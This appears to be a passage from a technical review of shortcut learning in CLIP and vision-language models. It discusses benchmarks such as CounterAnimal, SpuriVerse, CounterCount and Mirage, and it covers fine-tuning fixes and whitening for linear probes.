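Wang and colleagues based a test called CounterAnimal on CLIP's mistakes. They collected 300 to 800 photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife sightings, removed unclear pictures and labelled the backgrounds by hand. A CLIP model then classified every photograph, choosing among the thousand ImageNet class names. The researchers kept an animal if the model's accuracy on it varied by more than 5 per cent between backgrounds. Photographs with the background on which CLIP was most accurate became the "easy" group, and those with the background on which it was least accurate became the "hard" group.

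The final set contained 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs of 45 kinds of animal. The CLIP model recognised 97.6 per cent of polar bears on snow but only 70.9 per cent of those on grass. It recognised 87.8 per cent of vultures against the sky and 41.8 per cent of those in trees. The table shows the accuracy of this model and some others, in per cent.

| Model | Training images | Easy | Hard | Drop |
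|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, used to build the test | 400 million from LAION | 67.1 | 37.0 | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 400 million from LAION | 73.1 | 52.2 | 20.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 2 billion from LAION | 73.2 | 53.2 | 20.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 2 billion, strictly filtered | 85.0 | 70.6 | 14.4 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | 2 billion from LAION | 87.6 | 77.0 | 10.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0 | 75.0 | 10.0 |
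| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1 | 81.5 | 7.7 |

The drop in the first row is inflated because the researchers chose the backgrounds on which that model did worst. The other CLIP models weren't used to choose the backgrounds, and their scores still fell by 9 to 24 points. Training on five times as many images from the same source barely helped, but better filtering and a much larger model both did.

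The ImageNet models lost less accuracy than most CLIP models of similar size, but this does not prove that ImageNet is the safer training set. A test built from the mistakes of one kind of model tends to make the other kind look better, and the older tests may have favored CLIP in the same way.

The background may not be the main reason for the drops either. A vulture in a tree is more likely to be partly hidden than one in the sky. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025), which masks out parts of each image to see what CLIP relies on, attributes the drops mainly to viewpoint, size and confusion between similar animals. When *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) isolated the animal from its background before classifying it, the gap between easy and hard photographs stayed almost the same for two strong CLIP models, at about 10 points for one and 6 for the other. CounterAnimal is good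 evidence that CLIP's accuracy varies with the setting, but the background itself probably causes less of that variation than the CounterAnimal results suggest.

Theory also gives reason to doubt that CLIP's training method protects it from shortcuts. If photographs whose captions mention polar bears usually show snow, snow helps CLIP match a photograph to its caption, just as it would help a classifier predict a label. Wang and colleagues prove, for a simplified linear version of CLIP, that a prominent and strongly correlated cue causes large errors on conflict examples. They also fine-tuned real CLIP models on images in which each object class had a usual background colour. CLIP's objective gave no real advantage over ordinary supervised training, even when the captions named the colour.

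### Umbrellas in the sun

Testing VLMs for shortcuts requires questions about images in which a cue suggests a wrong answer. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for such cues among the 11,225 questions that GPT-4o got wrong in four existing benchmarks. In one of their examples, a person holds an umbrella in visible sunshine, and a model asked about the weather may answer that it is raining.

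GPT-4o picked out 1,717 errors that a spurious cue might explain, and human reviewers kept 194 of them. For each of the 194, the researchers generated ten images with the cue and ten without it. They kept the 124 cases in which at least one of three models scored at least 30 points lower with the cue. The researchers then tested fifteen models on these cases. The table gives accuracy in per cent for some of those models.

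| Model | Original photographs | Generated images with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.9 | 42.6 | 73.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 37.9 | 42.4 | 77.6 |
| o4-mini | 33.1 | 51.5 | 82.0 |
| o3 | 29.0 | 50.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4o | 15.3 | 47.0 | 82.7 |
| Guessing | 40.7 | 40.7 | 40.7 |

All fifteen models did worse than guessing on the original photographs. This was almost guaranteed for GPT-4o, since the test consists of questions it had already got wrong. The result is more informative about the other models, which evidently tend to make the same mistakes.

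Some cases are not spurious correlations in the usual sense. In 37.1 per cent, the model answered about the most conspicuous thing in the picture instead of the thing in the question, and a few others involved lookalikes, such as a mannequin mistaken for a person. Cases involving objects that usually appear together, which fit the definition best, made up 33.1 per cent.

### Five-legged dogs and missing spouts

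A model that recognises a dog can output "four" as its number of legs without counting them. This shortcut works on almost every photograph of a dog, but it fails when someone has edited in a fifth leg.

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) made many such edits. They added legs to animals and a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, removed pieces from chessboards, and altered flags, game boards, optical illusions and patterned grids. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini all answered every question about a set of unaltered images correctly. On the altered images, their average accuracy was 17.1 per cent overall and only 2.1 per cent for animals' legs. About three quarters of all their answers would have been right for the familiar version.

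Two benchmarks test newer models. For *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) generated 554 pairs of images that differ in the number of some part, such as a rabbit's ears. For *MissingBench-Verified*, Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed one essential part from real photographs, such as the spout of a kettle, and asked models whether that part was visible. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

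| Study | Models | Unaltered images | Altered images | People, altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vo and colleagues | Average of 5 | 100 | 17.1 | About 45 to 96 |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | Average of 16 | 91.6 | 49.5 | 97.5 |
| Luo and colleagues | Range of 9 | 94.2 to 99.8 | 39.6 to 70.1 | 97.6 |

The three tests use different tasks, so the rows do not measure progress over time. The human scores may also be somewhat inflated. Alzahrani and colleagues took the majority answer of 25 people for each image, which hides individual mistakes. Luo and colleagues re-edited any image that most of their three annotators got wrong. But the gap between people and models is too large for these choices to explain.

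Luo and colleagues tested nine models in October 2026. Gemini 3.8 Flash detected 70.1 per cent of the missing parts, Claude Sonnet 5.5 54.2 per cent and GPT-6.1 Sol 46.9 per cent. They did not test the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

#### Why say four when there are five?

The errors in CounterCount suggest a shortcut, because 77 per cent of the wrong answers on altered images were exactly the usual number. Models that were merely bad at counting would have given more varied wrong answers. The questions also do not require the spatial reasoning that makes the reflections in MIRA-Bench so hard.

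The usual number is often a sensible answer, though. Suppose one dog photograph in 10,000 shows five legs, and a model counts five legs on 1 per cent of normal dogs. When the model counts five, the chance that the dog has five legs is only about 1 per cent, so answering "four" anyway gives the fewest errors on ordinary photographs.

This defence is weaker when the user warns that the pictures may be altered. When Alzahrani and colleagues added this warning and an instruction to count only what is visible, average accuracy rose by only 4.3 points. The defence is also of little use to someone who uses a VLM to check equipment for missing parts. In CounterCount, models gave the usual number for 64 to 67 per cent of the images with parts removed, compared with 22 to 36 per cent of those with parts added.

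Recognising the object seems to trigger the error. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question changed almost nothing, so the name in the text is not the trigger. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points. Vo and colleagues found a larger effect from removing the background, which raised average accuracy from 17.1 to 38.1 per cent. For flags and boards, however, removing the background could change much of the familiar design.

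The encoder's output may already contain the right answer. Vo and colleagues trained linear probes on the output of VLMs' vision encoders, and the probes counted legs with 95.3 per cent accuracy. Luo and colleagues found that a probe inside Qwen3-VL-8B separated photographs edited to remove a part from the originals better than the model's own answers did. They warn that the probe may have detected traces of the editing instead of the missing part. The same objection may apply to the leg counts, because an image generator had added the extra legs.

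### Answers about images that nobody supplied

A VLM can also answer from the question alone. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions about images, such as what type of fracture an X-ray shows, without attaching the images. On average, the models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60 per cent of the time. When Gemini 3 Pro was asked to diagnose patients from missing medical images, its answers leaned towards serious illnesses, including melanoma and heart attacks.

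The researchers then ran four models on six benchmarks with the images removed. On average, the models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their normal accuracy, though the counts reported separately for three of the benchmarks imply a range of 47 to 75 per cent. Some of the remaining accuracy comes from lucky guesses. On MicroVQA, a set of five-option questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5 per cent with the images and about 44 per cent without them. Guessing would score 20 per cent, so the model kept a little over half of its above-chance accuracy.

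A text-only model provides strong evidence that questions can contain cues to their answers. Asadi and colleagues trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the leading VLMs and outscored radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. Without images, it must have used patterns in the wording and the answer options. The result shows that a model can score well on the benchmark without seeing the X-rays, but the VLMs may still use an image when they have one.

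To get a fairer test, the researchers discarded every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. About a quarter of the questions remained, and GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA fell to 15.4 per cent, which is below chance. This score doesn't measure how well the model interprets images either, because discarding the questions whose text points to the right answer leaves mostly conflict examples, in which the text points to a wrong one.

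Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, explain why training allows this behaviour. Let $Q$ be the question, $V$ the image and $A$ the answer. The best model that ignores images has a higher average loss than the best model overall by

$$H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V)$$

As in the audit of medical datasets, $H$ measures uncertainty, so this difference is how much the image reduces uncertainty about the answer once the question is known. If the answer to "How many legs does this dog have?" is "four" in 999 cases out of 1,000 and "three" in the other, using the image lowers the average loss by at most 0.008. Training therefore only weakly favours a model that uses the image. Ordinary training data also contain no questions with a missing image, so the model does not learn from them to say that an image is missing.

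### Size, reasoning and further training

**Size.** Larger CLIP models lost less accuracy on CounterAnimal, and within most families of open VLMs, though not Gemma 3, larger versions did better on CounterCount. The two commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, did worse on altered images than the best open models, although they are presumably larger. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 96.9 per cent on unaltered images, the highest of all, but only 47.5 per cent on altered ones. Vo and colleagues found that larger versions of Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL gave the familiar answer more often than smaller ones. Increasing a model's size may improve its perception of images, but may also strengthen its learned associations.

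When Alzahrani and colleagues had four models reason before answering, average accuracy on altered images rose by 3.8 points. In the tests by Vo and colleagues, reasoning helped most with missing chess pieces, where the three reasoning models scored 27 to 44 per cent and the other two scored about 9. It made no such difference with animals' legs. Reasoning may have helped with chess because a board can be checked square by square against the usual starting position.

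Accuracy rose with reasoning length to about 40 per cent, then fell as reasoning grew longer. Models may spend more time on questions they find hard, so the decline does not prove that thinking longer does harm. On SpuriVerse, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the original photographs from 16.1 to 25.0 per cent but left Qwen2.5-VL-7B's unchanged at 37.9 per cent. Telling the models to identify misleading cues first worked better, and the three models tested scored 42 to 52 per cent.

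**Fine-tuning on conflict examples** had the largest effect. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on some of the cues in SpuriVerse and tested them on photographs with other cues. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Fine-tuned on | Llama, unseen cues | Qwen, unseen cues | Llama, ordinary questions | Qwen, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.6 | 35.2 | 73.4 | 81.2 |
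| Ordinary questions | 48.8 | 34.4 | 71.2 | 79.8 |
| Generated conflict examples | 80.0 | 78.4 | 56.8 | 67.2 |
| Both | 71.2 | 64.8 | 64.7 | 74.5 |

Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned a general skill of attending to the whole scene. But the most obvious cue points to a wrong answer in every conflict example, so a model could also do well by learning to reject the answer that cue suggests. Such a model would do worse on ordinary questions, where the most obvious cue is usually right. Accuracy on ordinary questions did fall, by 14 to 17 points, and adding ordinary questions to the training set roughly halved the drop.

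*Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) trained two Qwen models to count legs on simple computer-drawn animals. The models' accuracy on Vo and colleagues' images of altered animals rose from zero to between 22 and 35 per cent, but the gains on logos and other subjects were smaller and less consistent.

Ahmed and colleagues used a similar approach to stop models from answering questions about missing images. They paired each training question with the right image, a blank one, a wrong image of the same kind and an unrelated image, and trained the model to decline in the last three cases. Across ten models, some trained more than once, the rate of unsupported answers fell from 45–88 per cent to 3–18 per cent. Most of the remaining errors involved a wrong image of the same kind, such as another patient's X-ray. The trained models also sometimes refused to answer about a valid image. The rate of these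 refusals ranged from 3.5 to 25 per cent across four training runs of one model, so it depended heavily on chance.

### From the encoder to a small classifier

Many people take only the image encoder from a web-trained model and train only a linear probe on their own images. The probe, like the hospital's new last layer in the scanner example, can learn a shortcut from that small collection, no matter how varied the encoder's training images were.

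*Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) measured how much better a model did on images without the usual cues than its accuracy on images with those cues would predict. This advantage shrank significantly when a new last layer was trained on ImageNet over CLIP's frozen image encoder. Since the encoder had not changed, the loss must have come from replacing the text-based classifier with a layer trained on ImageNet.

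Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, identify one reason why a probe may prefer the cue. Training usually penalises large weights. The penalty can be written as

$$\sum_k w_k^2 = \sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the probe's weight on direction $k$ of the encoder's output, $\lambda_k$ is the variance along that direction, and $v_k$ is how far the score moves when the output changes by one standard deviation along that direction. The larger the variance, the smaller the weight needed to move the score by a given $v_k$.

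If the background has a standard deviation of 3 and the bird's shape has a standard deviation of 1, the probe needs a weight of 1/3 on the background to move the score by one point per standard deviation. This gives a squared-weight penalty of 1/9. For the bird's shape to have the same influence, the probe needs a weight of 1, and the penalty is 1, nine times as large.

Whitening removes this difference. It centres the encoder's outputs, removes the correlations between their dimensions and rescales every direction to a variance of 1. The probe then trains on the transformed outputs as usual, and the method doesn't require knowing what the cue is.

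On Waterbirds, whitening raised the worst-group accuracy of a probe on a ResNet-50 by 13.5 percentage points. It also helped significantly on CelebA, but not on a text task. The Waterbirds validation images had roughly the same mix of birds and backgrounds as the training images, so a balanced validation set cannot explain the gain there, as it might for some other methods that use no group labels. When Holstege and colleagues added whitening to DFR, which already retrains the last layer on balanced groups, it helped on Waterbirds but made no significant difference on CelebA.

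These experiments used two image encoders, a ResNet-50 and a DINO-pretrained transformer, both fine-tuned on the biased data. Neither was trained on captions, so the size of the effect for CLIP is uncertain.

Whitening also relies on the cue varying more than the core feature. That is plausible for a background that fills most of the picture, but less plausible for the faint trace a scanner leaves, which whitening could make easier for the probe to use.
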